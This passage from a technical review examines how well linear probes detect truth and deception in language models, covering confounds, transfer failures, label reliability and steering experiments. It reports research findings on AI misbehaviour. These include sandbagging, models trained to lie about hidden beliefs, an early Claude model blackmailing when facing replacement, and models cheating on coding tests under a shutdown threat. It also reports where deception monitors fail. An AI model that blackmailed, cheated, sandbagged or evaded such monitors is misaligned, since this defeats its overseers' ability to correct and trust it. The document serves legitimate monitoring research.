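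The researcher can often assign the values of the remaining markers at random. If chance decides whether the harmful or the harmless request gets the longer wording, length agrees with the concept in about half of the pairs and is reversed in the rest. The average difference in score is then close to 2a, and a direction that responds only to length gets about 50% pairwise accuracy. This works for several markers at once if the researcher randomizes each one separately. Random assignment also avoids the need to write pairs for every combination of markers, which would take 1,024 versions with ten markers.

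Some markers are hard to handle this way because they are closely tied to the concept. True statements are usually more likely than false ones and contain words that occur together more often. If anything, minimal pairs about well-known facts make this worse, because the whole difference comes from the changed word. Negation and prompts that make the false answer likely can reverse these markers, as in the tests above, but each method adds a new feature, such as the word "not" or an instruction to disobey.

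The hardest properties to separate from truth are those that coincide with it in every statement researchers can confidently label. Levinstein and Herrmann list several, including "true and easily verified online" and "accepted by the scientific community". Pairs about common misconceptions can separate truth from popular belief, because the false statement is the more popular one. Separating truth from scientific consensus would require statements on which the consensus is wrong and the researcher knows the right answer. Almost no such pairs are available, although an operator might well want to use the probe on questions that science has not settled.

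## Results on data built in other ways

Held-out pairs usually share much more with the training pairs than just the concept. The same person or language model wrote both from the same instructions, and one rule determined all the labels. High accuracy on such pairs shows that a direction works on more data built the same way. Data that someone else built for another purpose will probably lack the accidental features of the first set, so a direction that relies on one of those features should do worse on it. Unlike the tests in the previous section, which each needed a named confound, this test doesn't require the researcher to know what the feature is.

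How much such a test can reveal depends on what the two datasets still share:

| What is new | What usually stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Template, instructions and format | Train on lies about geography, test on lies about science |
| Templates | Format, and an instruction to deceive | Train on plain answers, test on answers in pirate speech |
| Formats | A prompt that brings about the deception | Train on single statements, test on long role-played dialogues |
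| Origin of the behaviour | Perhaps only the rule for labelling | Train on lies that a prompt requests, test on a model that lies because of its training |

Changing only the topic is a weak test. *Rift* (2026) reports a logistic regression probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on lies in one subject and tested on two others. All six combinations of training and test subject gave an AUROC of 1.000. But the lies in every subject came from the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. When the probe was trained on geography and tested on science, AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, including the earliest, as one would expect if the probe detects wording.

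### The 2024 comparison of truth probes

In 2024, *How well do truth probes generalise?* ran a much broader test, training probes on each of 18 datasets from three papers, with eight methods and at ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat. It trained each probe on 400 questions from one dataset and tested it on up to 2,000 questions from each of the others. The datasets covered very different tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive, choosing the right answer to a science question, and deciding whether one number was larger than another.

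Three of the eight methods use pair membership. Contrast-Consistent Search needs both answers to a question for its loss. The other two subtract the mean activation of a question's answers from each answer's activation, then apply principal component analysis or logistic regression. The subtraction removes whatever the answers share, including the topic. It helped principal component analysis considerably but made little difference to logistic regression, probably because principal component analysis finds the axis with the most variation, which is often topic unless it is removed, while logistic regression is trained on labels and so already gives little weight to features that don't predict the answer. The subtraction doesn't change difference in means, because the shared parts cancel anyway.

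The best probe was a difference-in-means direction from layer 21, trained on encyclopedia entries and their categories. It recovered 92.8% of the best available accuracy on average, but even guessing can score high on this measure, as an earlier section explained. Linear discriminant analysis, which rescales the difference in means by how much each coordinate varies, did better than difference in means on held-out questions from the training dataset but worse on other datasets. A researcher who chose between the two methods by held-out accuracy would have picked the one that transfers less well.

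Transfer also varied with the source of the data. When the author grouped the datasets by how well probes transferred between them, the groups matched the three source papers. Each paper had its own prompt format, so the probes evidently picked up some of the format along with truth.

For nearly all datasets, the evaluation compared true and false answers to the same question, so the results have the same limits as pairwise accuracy.

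The author also used TruthfulQA, whose false answers sound plausible, to test whether the probes merely tracked how likely a statement is. By this test, 94.6% of the probes that recovered over 80% of accuracy measured something beyond likelihood. A researcher who worked on one of the three source papers replied with evidence from negated statements. In two sets of these statements, truth correlated at −0.63 and −0.89 with the log probability that Llama-2-70B gave to a statement, yet truth probes still often transferred to these sets. He also found that transfer improved with model size.

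### New prompts and new styles

Later work studied deception instead of true and false statements, and the results were less consistent. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested the familiar design that puts the same statement after an honest instruction and after a deceptive one. They trained logistic regression probes on about 200 facts, leaving out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probes' input did not show whether the statement was true. Then they applied the probes to ten datasets of honest and deceptive responses that Gemma 2 9B had written itself.

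With the default instructions, AUROC averaged 0.689. It was 0.984 on a game whose prompt openly tells the model to lie, and 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they believe. Probes trained directly on the evaluation datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations did contain something that separated the two classes.

To find out what drives these differences, they trained 2,000 probes with various instruction pairs, facts, layers and token choices. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely each factor varied. The instruction pairs ranged from white lies to forgery, while the test on Gemma included only three layers. With a wider range of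 layers, the layer would probably have explained more.

An instruction pair about dishonesty under pressure raised the MASK figure from 0.374 to 0.697. Choosing the best targeted pair separately for each dataset gave an average of 0.797, but that choice used the same labels as the evaluation. A single pair chosen on 150 separate examples averaged 0.721, which is the fairer figure. A pair chosen on half of a dataset also ranked first on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. Some pairs therefore seem to suit some kinds of deception, but an operator would have to know the kind in advance.

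An example from Natarajan and colleagues suggests why the default probe fails. A prompt casts the model as a spokesperson for Boeing and tells it to protect the company's reputation. The model still answers a question about software faults truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe reacts when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. If so, this is the compliance confound that von Klinski and colleagues found in most of the probes they tested.

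Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, made a smaller change and saw an even larger drop. He trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, using 1,000 factual questions that the model answered under an honest or a deceptive instruction. AUROC on held-out examples was at least 0.998 for every size. When he added a request for a style, such as pirate speech, slang or sarcasm, the average AUROC across eight styles fell to 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B.

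In a second experiment, he added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for 27B. Kumar concludes that the fragility, including its growth from 4B to 27B, came from narrow training data. His own controls support a weaker conclusion. These are the average AUROCs on the four styles that he kept out of training:

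| Probe | 4B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, plain training data | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Second experiment, plain training data | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Second experiment, four styles added | 0.979 | 0.983 |

Adding styles raised AUROC by about 0.06. Most of the recovery on the 27B model came before that addition, and Kumar attributes it to the second experiment reading layer 34 instead of layer 27. A probe can thus look perfect on held-out examples at two layers but still work after a change of style at only one of them.

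It is also unclear what the probe detects. In 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had ignored the instruction and given the correct answer. A perfect detector of false answers would have an AUROC of about 0.80 to 0.86 on these labels, because it could not distinguish those correct answers from the ones in the honest class. Kumar's probes reached 0.998 and did equally well whether or not the model had lied, so they apparently detect that the model has been instructed to deceive. Kumar points out that the same could be true of the probes with varied styles.

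### AUROC below 0.5

Kumar also tested transfer between three kinds of deception. For the 27B model, each row gives the AUROCs of one probe:

| Training data | Factual questions | Role-play | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| MASK | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.502 means that the direction ranks the two classes practically at chance. An AUROC of 0.147 means that it separates them fairly well but ranks honest responses above deceptive ones. Flipping the direction's sign would raise this AUROC to 0.853, because the AUROCs of w and −w add up to 1. A strong confound that points the other way in the new data can cause such a reversal, as in the pairs with a reversed marker in the previous section.

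In an experiment from August 2026, probes trained on role-played deception worked in reverse on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. The experiment used responses that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had released with their 2025 deception probes, all written by Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded the activations of five smaller models as they processed that text. AUROC was between 0.157 and 0.273 for all five models, with standard errors of at most 0.016. The average over all 30 transfers between three datasets was 0.468, which is close to chance (0.5) because it combines probes that worked with probes that worked in reverse.

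Flipping the sign would have raised the five sandbagging results to between 0.73 and 0.84. But choosing the sign requires labels from the new data, because the scores alone don't show whether deceptive responses score high or low. One honest and one deceptive response, drawn at random, would indicate the right sign with a probability of 73–84%, and a majority vote over five such pairs would do so with a probability of 87–97%. But for rare behaviour, even five confirmed examples may be hard to get. A monitor used on both role-play and sandbagging would also need opposite signs for the two, and therefore a way to tell them apart.

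The reversal does not always occur with these two datasets. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also trained on the role-play data and tested on sandbagging, with one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B. They used layer 15, about halfway through the model, and got an AUROC of 0.606. The August test used a layer about a quarter of the way through and got 0.157. The two tests also fitted their probes differently. The difference in format between the datasets may matter as well, since the role-play responses are free dialogue and the sandbagging responses are multiple-choice answers.

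Yoo and Skapars then tested whether the role-play data contained a better direction. They reduced the activations to their 100 main axes of variation and searched for a small set of axes on which a probe, still fitted to role-play, did well on sandbagging. With about 14 axes, AUROC rose from 0.606 to 0.832, close to the 0.869 of a probe trained on sandbagging itself. The search needed sandbagging labels, so an operator without them could not use it. A version without such labels, in which a language model used examples to judge which axes looked general, reached only 0.662 on sandbagging, but it raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports of insider trading.

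On another dataset, nearly every probe tends to score honest responses above lies. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained six kinds of probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and tested them at two layers. In one of their test sets, a response counts as a lie if the model denies having hazardous knowledge that it has. Eleven of the twelve AUROCs on this set were between 0.12 and 0.19, while a probe trained within the set reached 0.94 or 0.95. Moustafa and colleagues call this reversal anti-transfer and infer that the model represents the two kinds of lie in opposite ways. A simpler possibility is that the probes respond to tone or caution, since a careful denial may resemble the honest answers in their training data more than a frank answer about a hazardous task does.

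### Predicting transfer from geometry

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how close two directions are to parallel, with 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It is a poor guide to how similarly two directions rank new inputs, but a modified version is a very good one.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B using sets of true and false statements they built for five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these sets transferred well to the others. They failed, with AUROCs of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. They also failed on a set where the prompt asks for dishonesty and a true statement counts as the lie. A single probe trained on all the datasets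 did well on all of them. In a separate comparison, probes trained on ordinary truths reached 0.74 on sycophantic lies with the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 with the chat version, so chat training appears to have made the probes transfer less well to these lies.

To compare an old direction u with the best direction v for new data, they used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv))

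Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the new data, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Without Σ, the formula would be the ordinary cosine similarity. The numerator is the covariance between the scores u·x and v·x, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the Mahalanobis cosine similarity is the correlation between the two directions' scores on the new data. Differences between the two directions along axes where the new activations hardly vary have almost no effect on it. This matters because the activations had 8,192 coordinates but varied mainly along fewer than 100 axes.

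In a follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying and colleagues explain why this number predicts AUROC. They start from the formula given earlier, AUROC = Φ(s/√2), where s is now the signal-to-noise ratio of the old direction's scores on the new data. Suppose that v separates the new classes almost completely. Its score then carries nearly the same information as the label itself, so the similarity is close to the correlation between u's score and a label of +1 or −1. If half of the inputs are positive, and scores are measured in units of the standard deviation within a class, the covariance with the label is s/2 and the total variance of the score is 1 + s²/4. The correlation is

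(s/2) / √(1 + s²/4) = s/√(4 + s²)

Both AUROC and the similarity rise steeply near s = 0 and flatten out for large s. The two curves bend in nearly the same way, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line:

| Similarity | s | AUROC | Straight line through the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | −1.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 1.15 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
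| 0.75 | 2.27 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

A negative similarity predicts a reversed sign. The derivation assumes that the scores are normally distributed within each class, that the classes are equally large, and that v is the Fisher direction. This is the difference between the class means multiplied by the inverse of the average covariance within a class, and it separates the classes better than any other direction relative to their spread. In practice, logistic regression gives similar results. If v's own separation z is not large, the similarity becomes

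(s/z) √((1 + z²/4)/(1 + s²/4))

and the line has a different slope for each dataset. In all the datasets that Ying and colleagues tested, z was above 20.

On real data, a straight-line fit to Mahalanobis cosine similarity explained 98% of the variance in AUROC in the first paper. The follow-up covers 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, with several layers and three models, and the fit explained at least 93% of the variance in every condition. With ordinary cosine similarity, the figure fell as low as 6%. With the Mahalanobis version, it fell to 79% when a difference-in-means direction replaced v, because that direction can be far from the Fisher direction.

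These results are less useful for prediction than they sound, because finding v requires labelled examples from the new data, which are enough to compute the AUROC directly. Since v's score nearly reproduces the labels, the high figure mostly reflects how closely correlation with the labels tracks AUROC. The formula does offer a better way to compare directions, and it shows that a low ordinary cosine similarity is not evidence that two probes will disagree.

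### Lies that no prompt requests

In all the tests so far, something in the prompt led the model to deceive. Safety researchers worry most about a model that has acquired a hidden aim in training and lies about it without being prompted to. There are no confirmed examples of capable models like this to test on, so researchers train substitutes, which they call model organisms.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models with hidden behaviours from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. For each, they wrote a prompt that described the behaviour, such as believing that the user is female and denying any knowledge of the user's gender. They collected the model's responses under this prompt, had another model make small corrections, and then trained the model on the responses without the prompt. The trained models write out their reasoning before they answer. When asked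 to translate a sentence into French, one of them reasons that the user is a woman and chooses feminine word endings. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the gender and should deny this, then denies it.

They tested four detectors. One is a probe in the style of the 2025 deception probes, and another is a new probe, Did-You-Lie, trained on conversations that end with a question about whether the model lied. A third classifies the probabilities a model gives to "yes" and "no" on unrelated questions. The fourth is a language model that reads the written reasoning. On prompted lies, all four did better on more capable models, over a range of 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. On the two Qwen models before the extra training, the two probes and the classifier of unrelated answers had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies.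 On trained-in lies, the four detectors had these results:

| Detector | Median balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe in the style of 2025 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.65 |
| Probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.50 |
| Reader of the written reasoning | 0.82 |

The reader scored 0.82 partly because Cooney and colleagues kept only models that state their hidden belief in their reasoning. It would have more difficulty with a model that also concealed the belief there.

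The older probe and the classifier of unrelated answers also failed when Cooney and colleagues produced the gender behaviour with a prompt instead of training. Both apparently can't detect this kind of secret in either form, so the drop to 0.52 doesn't by itself show that training, as opposed to prompting, causes the older probe to fail. The Did-You-Lie probe is clearer evidence that training matters, since it worked on the prompted version and lost most of its accuracy on the trained one.

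Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the released threshold code for the 2025 probes. After they corrected it, the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2% in their replication.

### Can the labels be trusted?

Each of these scores compares a probe with labels, and the labels may be wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples that they can confidently call strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Labelling a response this way requires a claim about the model's beliefs and goals, which are seldom clear from its words alone.

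They describe three ways a label can fail. First, the behaviour may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives a predator, but presumably without considering what the predator will think, whereas a poker player bluffs because of the effect on an opponent. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be closer to the opossum. Second, the model may be playing a part, like the characters in the previous section, since many datasets obtain deception by placing the model in a fictional scene. Third, a prompt may change what the model believes, so that a false answer is an honest mistake.

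Smith and colleagues recommend testing a behaviour in altered situations. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden might be misleading its owner, or it might have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, habit is the better explanation. Researchers can similarly change a model's prompt to check whether its deception depends on what the other party believes.

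They also consider five ways around the problem, and regard all of them as useful but insufficient:

- Detect statements that the model believes to be false, and ignore intent. A researcher still has to establish the belief.
- Take labels from the model's written reasoning. This works for present models, but future ones may not reason so openly.
- Train model organisms. Their beliefs and motives are about as hard to determine as those of other models.
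- Collect deception that occurs naturally.
- Train on simple cases and hope that the detector generalizes. Confirming that it does would again take trustworthy examples of the complex cases.

Cooney and colleagues' evidence supports much of this. They reviewed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. Many of them were built from Llama 3.3 70B, which falsely answered that it had hidden aims or similar faults on 17–27% of yes/no questions even before it was trained to have them. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their own method is also partly circular. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, a researcher needs a setting where the lie is already detectable, so lies that can't be detected this way are never tested.

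### Narrow training data or wrong labels

How far could bad labels account for the poor transfer scores? Suppose that a share e of the labels in each class is wrong at random and the classes are equally large. A detector with a true AUROC of A will then appear to have

½ + (1 − 2e)(A − ½)

With 20% of labels wrong, a perfect detector appears to have an AUROC of 0.80. Random label errors pull every score towards 0.5. They can push a good detector below 0.5 only if more than half of the labels are wrong, so they can't explain results such as 0.147.

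Systematic label errors can lower or raise a probe's score. One dataset from Ying and colleagues counts true statements as lies when the prompt asks for dishonesty, because telling the truth then goes against what the user expects. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths. Part of this reversal comes from the definition of a lie, since von Klinski and colleagues would label the same statements the other way round. Wrong labels can also make a bad detector look good if they record the feature it responds to, as in Kumar's data, where the instruction determined the label.

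The rival explanation is that the probes were trained on too narrow a range of examples. Experiments that changed only the training data directly support it, such as Kumar's gain of 0.06 and the good results of the probe trained on all of Ying and colleagues' datasets. But more variety doesn't always help. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions, separately and together, and the full mixture was never the best choice. The probe trained on all datasets was also tested on new examples from those same datasets, so its success shows that one direction can fit them all, but not that it would work on another dataset. The near-perfect scores of probes trained on their own test source don't show that the labels are correct, because a probe can learn a mislabelled distinction as easily as a correct one.

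The two explanations apply to different parts of the evidence. When Kumar asked for pirate speech, the labelling rule stayed the same, so the fall in AUROC could come from narrow training data or a poor choice of layer, but not from the labels. The same is true of transfer between plain statements of fact, whose labels are hardly in dispute. For sandbagging, role-play and trained-in lies, the kind of behaviour and the reliability of the labels change together. When the Did-You-Lie probe fails on a trained model, the training may have moved the signal to somewhere the probe doesn't read from, or the model may have learned its denial as a habit and no longer represent it as a lie. Written reasoning that mentions the secret is evidence against a habit, but the training data included such reasoning, so it could be part of the same habit. Cooney and colleagues therefore also tested whether models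 acted on the belief in tasks that differed from the training questions. Their gender models did so on 60–78% of those prompts, which makes a pure habit less likely but doesn't rule it out.

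## Whether the model uses the direction

All the results so far come from reading activations without changing them. They show how well a score tracks a concept, but the model's output may not depend on the activation's component along w. To find out, a researcher has to change the activation and observe the effect on the output.

### A readable feature that has no effect

Suppose a model's activation is (c, c), where c is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The later layers use only the first coordinate, and the model answers "true" if that coordinate is positive and "false" otherwise.

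The direction (0, 1) picks out the second coordinate and orders every pair of a true and a false statement correctly. But a researcher could set the second coordinate to any value without changing any of the model's answers. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such features epiphenomenal, meaning present in the activations but not causally connected to the outputs.

### Four kinds of evidence

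Zou and colleagues sort experiments on a direction into four kinds:

- Correlation: the researcher measures how well the scores predict the concept.
- Manipulation: the researcher strengthens or suppresses the activity along the direction and compares the model's behaviour with a baseline.
- Termination: the researcher removes the activity and measures how much performance falls, as in a lesion study in neuroscience. This tests whether the activity is necessary.
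- Recovery: the researcher removes the concept completely, puts back only the identified activity, and measures how much performance returns. This tests whether the activity is sufficient.

Held-out pairwise accuracy, AUROC and the transfer results in the previous section are all evidence of correlation. Predicting the concept on a new kind of data only shows that the correlation is more general. Zou and colleagues warn that a direction that works for reading may not work for control, and they place more trust in reading methods that allow control.

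### Adding a direction and projecting it out

Manipulation usually means steering, in which the researcher adds a multiple of w to the activation while the model runs:

x′ = x + αw

This raises the score by α|w|², or lowers it if α is negative. For termination, the researcher projects w out:

x′ = x − (w·x / |w|²) w

Projecting a unit vector w out of an activation x changes the score from w·x to w·x − w·x = 0, whatever the input. For example, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the original score is 2.0. Adding 3w gives (3.8, 3.4), with a score of 5.0, and projecting w out gives (0.8, −0.6), with a score of 0. Neither operation changes the part of the activation perpendicular to w.

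The two-coordinate model shows what the results can mean. Here the researcher adds 3w to the activation of a false statement, (−1, −1), or projects w out of every activation:

| Direction w | Pairwise accuracy | Answer to the false statement after adding 3w | Answers after projecting w out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100% | "True" | "False" every time |
| (0, 1) | 100% | "False", as before | Unchanged |
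| (0.71, 0.71) | 100% | "True" | "False" every time |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 50% | "True" | Unchanged |

Three of the directions have perfect pairwise accuracy, and one of those has no effect on the answers. The direction in the last row gives every statement a score of zero, yet adding it still flips the answer by moving the activation to about (1.1, −3.1), a combination that no real input produces. Successful steering therefore shows that the later layers respond to a push along w, but not that the model's activations vary along w in normal use. A large push is especially likely to move the activations outside their normal range.

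Projecting out a direction can miss a feature the model uses. Suppose the model instead adds the two coordinates and answers "true" if the sum is positive. It now uses both, but removing either (1, 0) or (0, 1) changes no answers because the other coordinate still carries the information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states more generally in its subtitle that single-direction ablation (removal) is not a necessity test. Training a new probe on the projected activations would reveal the remaining copy.

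| Test | If behaviour changes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Adding w | The model responds to a push of this size along w | The model may not use w, or the push may be too small or at the wrong layer |
| Projecting w out | The behaviour depended on something in this component, or the removal caused general damage | The model doesn't need this component, but may use a copy of the information |

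### Amnesic probing

The removal test for probes goes back to *Amnesic Probing*, in which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied which grammatical information BERT, an early language model, uses to predict words. They trained a linear classifier to read a property such as part of speech, projected out the directions it used, and trained another classifier on what remained. They repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT still predicted words.

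They added two controls. One removed the same number of random directions, to measure the damage that any removal of that size would cause. The other gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step, to check whether the lost property could account for the damage. These are their results, in percent, for activations from BERT's last layer:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
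|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are an example of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. A probe finds them far more often than the 59% expected from guessing, yet BERT predicts words slightly better without them. Part of speech clearly matters, since removing it lowers word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowers it by only about 4. The drop to 7.1% after removing grammatical relations is much weaker evidence than it appears, because removing 738 random directions out of BERT's 768 dimensions does nearly as much damage.

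Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for prediction. But with only six properties, they could easily have missed a moderately strong correlation.

A finding that information is "unused" also holds only under the conditions of the test. In the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points. The boundaries also mattered more in the middle layers than in the last layer in that setting, so the model may have finished using them by then.

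Later layers can restore information removed from an earlier one. In a test where the words were visible to the model, Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers and trained new probes on the layers after it. The new probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The method removes only what a linear classifier can detect, and later layers can apparently make the remaining traces linear again. If behaviour survives a removal at an early layer, the reason may be that later layers rebuilt the feature, not that the model does not use it.

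*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) replaces the repeated classifiers with mean projection and LEACE, in the expectation that these erasure methods remove the target information more precisely. Unrelated damage was the main problem with grammatical relations, and removing fewer directions would cause less of it.

### Cases where reading and steering agree

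In an early success, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave LLaMA-2 models a prompt with two Spanish words, their supposed translations, and a label of TRUE or FALSE for each. The model then had to label a third translation. To find out where to intervene, they first ran a similar prompt about cities and replaced single activations with those from a version whose final statement was true. Replacing activations at the end of the statement strongly affected the answer.

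They then added truth directions at those positions for false translations and subtracted them for true ones. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed. An effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally does true ones, or the reverse. The directions came from statements on other subjects:

| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
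|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| "x is larger than y" | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| The same, plus "x is smaller than y" | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The directions can change the model's answers, but accuracy is a poor guide to how much. Logistic regression and difference in means classified the translations about equally well but had very different effects on the 13B model. Adding the "smaller" statements made the probes more accurate on translations but reduced their effect on the same model.

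Some of the difference between the methods may come from the size of the push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each push so that the probe would give the average false statement the score of the average true one. The push for difference in means is then the whole vector between the two class means, while the push for logistic regression is only the component of that vector along w, which is shorter unless the two directions are parallel.

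The last row uses text with a likely or unlikely final word instead of true and false statements. Probes trained on this text did worse than chance on some sets of statements, but the difference in means from the same text worked well for steering. Likelihood and truth correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish translations, so the model may have been responding to likelihood.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, moved the activation of a premise along a truth direction. They then measured whether the activation of a related hypothesis also moved along it, rather than whether the model's answers changed. Their results suggest that the model uses such directions to draw inferences from its context. But irrelevant context often changed the scores too, so the directions were not reliable measures of truth, even if the model uses them.

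The most extensive recent case is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of its own model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions. To reduce confounds, they also removed the main axes along which activations on emotionally neutral text varied.

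Several tests validated these vectors before they were used for steering. In large collections of other documents, the passages that scored highest on each vector expressed the corresponding emotion. The vectors also responded to prompts that implied an emotion without naming it, such as a message about a dog's death. Another test changed only a number in the prompt, such as the dose of a painkiller that a user reported taking. The score for "afraid" rose as the dose became dangerous.

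Sofroniew and colleagues then had the model choose between 64 activities in all 4,032 ordered pairs, and gave each activity an Elo rating, as used in chess. Activities' scores on the "blissful" vector correlated with these ratings at 0.71, and their scores on "hostile" at −0.74. Steering half of the activities with "blissful" raised their ratings by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half of its comparisons would win about 77% of them after the "blissful" change and about 15% after the "hostile" one.

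The pushes were large, at half the length of a typical activation, so these two results alone could reflect an unnatural intervention. The agreement across 35 emotion vectors is better evidence. The effect of steering with each vector correlated at 0.85 with how well its scores had predicted preferences. But these are not 35 independent tests, because the vectors differ mainly in pleasantness.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that an early version of the model blackmailed someone in 22% of test scenarios in which it faced replacement. Steering with "desperate" raised this rate and steering with "calm" lowered it, and both vectors had the same effects on cheating in impossible coding tasks. Moderate steering with "angry" also increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company the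 secret it could have used for blackmail, and so lost its leverage. A researcher who tested only one strength could easily misjudge what this vector does.

### Cases where they part

Other experiments found near-perfect detection with little or no control. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a case with control and a case without it. In the first, a single direction distinguished two ways of presenting data, and adding it switched the output between them. In the second, a direction detected perfectly whether a named entity is real (AUROC 1.000), but it was at 83° to the direction that makes the model refuse to answer. An angle that large doesn't prove that a detection direction is useless for steering, since many directions can separate the same classes. The paper concludes that the angle is not a reliable test, so the researcher has to add the direction and measure the result.

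*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested this with probes that predicted which of three types of behaviour a model's written reasoning would show. Across 11,556 generations, adding a probe direction had no more effect than adding random directions. For one type, none of 726 examples changed. For another, adding eight directions at once at the greatest strength changed 14 of 57 examples (about 25%), while no single direction changed more than 5%. The third type had too few examples to draw a conclusion.

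The gap between detection and steering also depends on the model and the layer. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025), a probe on Qwen had an AUROC of 1.0, and steering succeeded in 65.3% of cases. A probe on Dolphin had an AUROC of 0.996, and steering toward empathy succeeded in 94.4% of cases, but steering away from it made the output break down. Two layers of Qwen were equally good for detection, but steering succeeded 58.3% of the time at one and 75% at the other.

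Two experiments posted on forums in 2026, each by a single author, tested subtraction or removal more directly. One studied refusal and sycophancy. For sycophancy in Llama-3, directions from difference in means and logistic regression both detected the behaviour, and adding or subtracting either one changed it. Projecting out the difference-in-means direction reduced sycophancy, but projecting out the logistic regression direction had no effect. For refusal in Gemma-2, projecting out the logistic regression direction reduced refusals, while projecting out the difference-in-means direction raised them by 3 points.

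The author blames confounds for such failures. When the author removed the main axis of variation within the classes and recomputed the difference in means, projecting out the new direction lowered Gemma-2's refusals by 17 points. Some figures in the post conflict. The author claims an AUROC of at least 0.91 for every direction but lists one at 0.49, and refers to four model families but names three in the main results.

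The other experiment gave Gemma-2-2B a coding test it had already failed seven times, a threat of shutdown, and a setting that would fake a pass. The model cheated in 26% of unsteered runs. Adding directions for "calm" and "confident" raised this to 44%, and subtracting them lowered it to 4%. A probe was then trained to recognize cheating from the activations during a response, and its direction was subtracted while the model wrote new responses. Averaged over three conditions, cheating did not change according to one language model judge and fell by 9 points according to another. Nearly all of that fall came from one condition.

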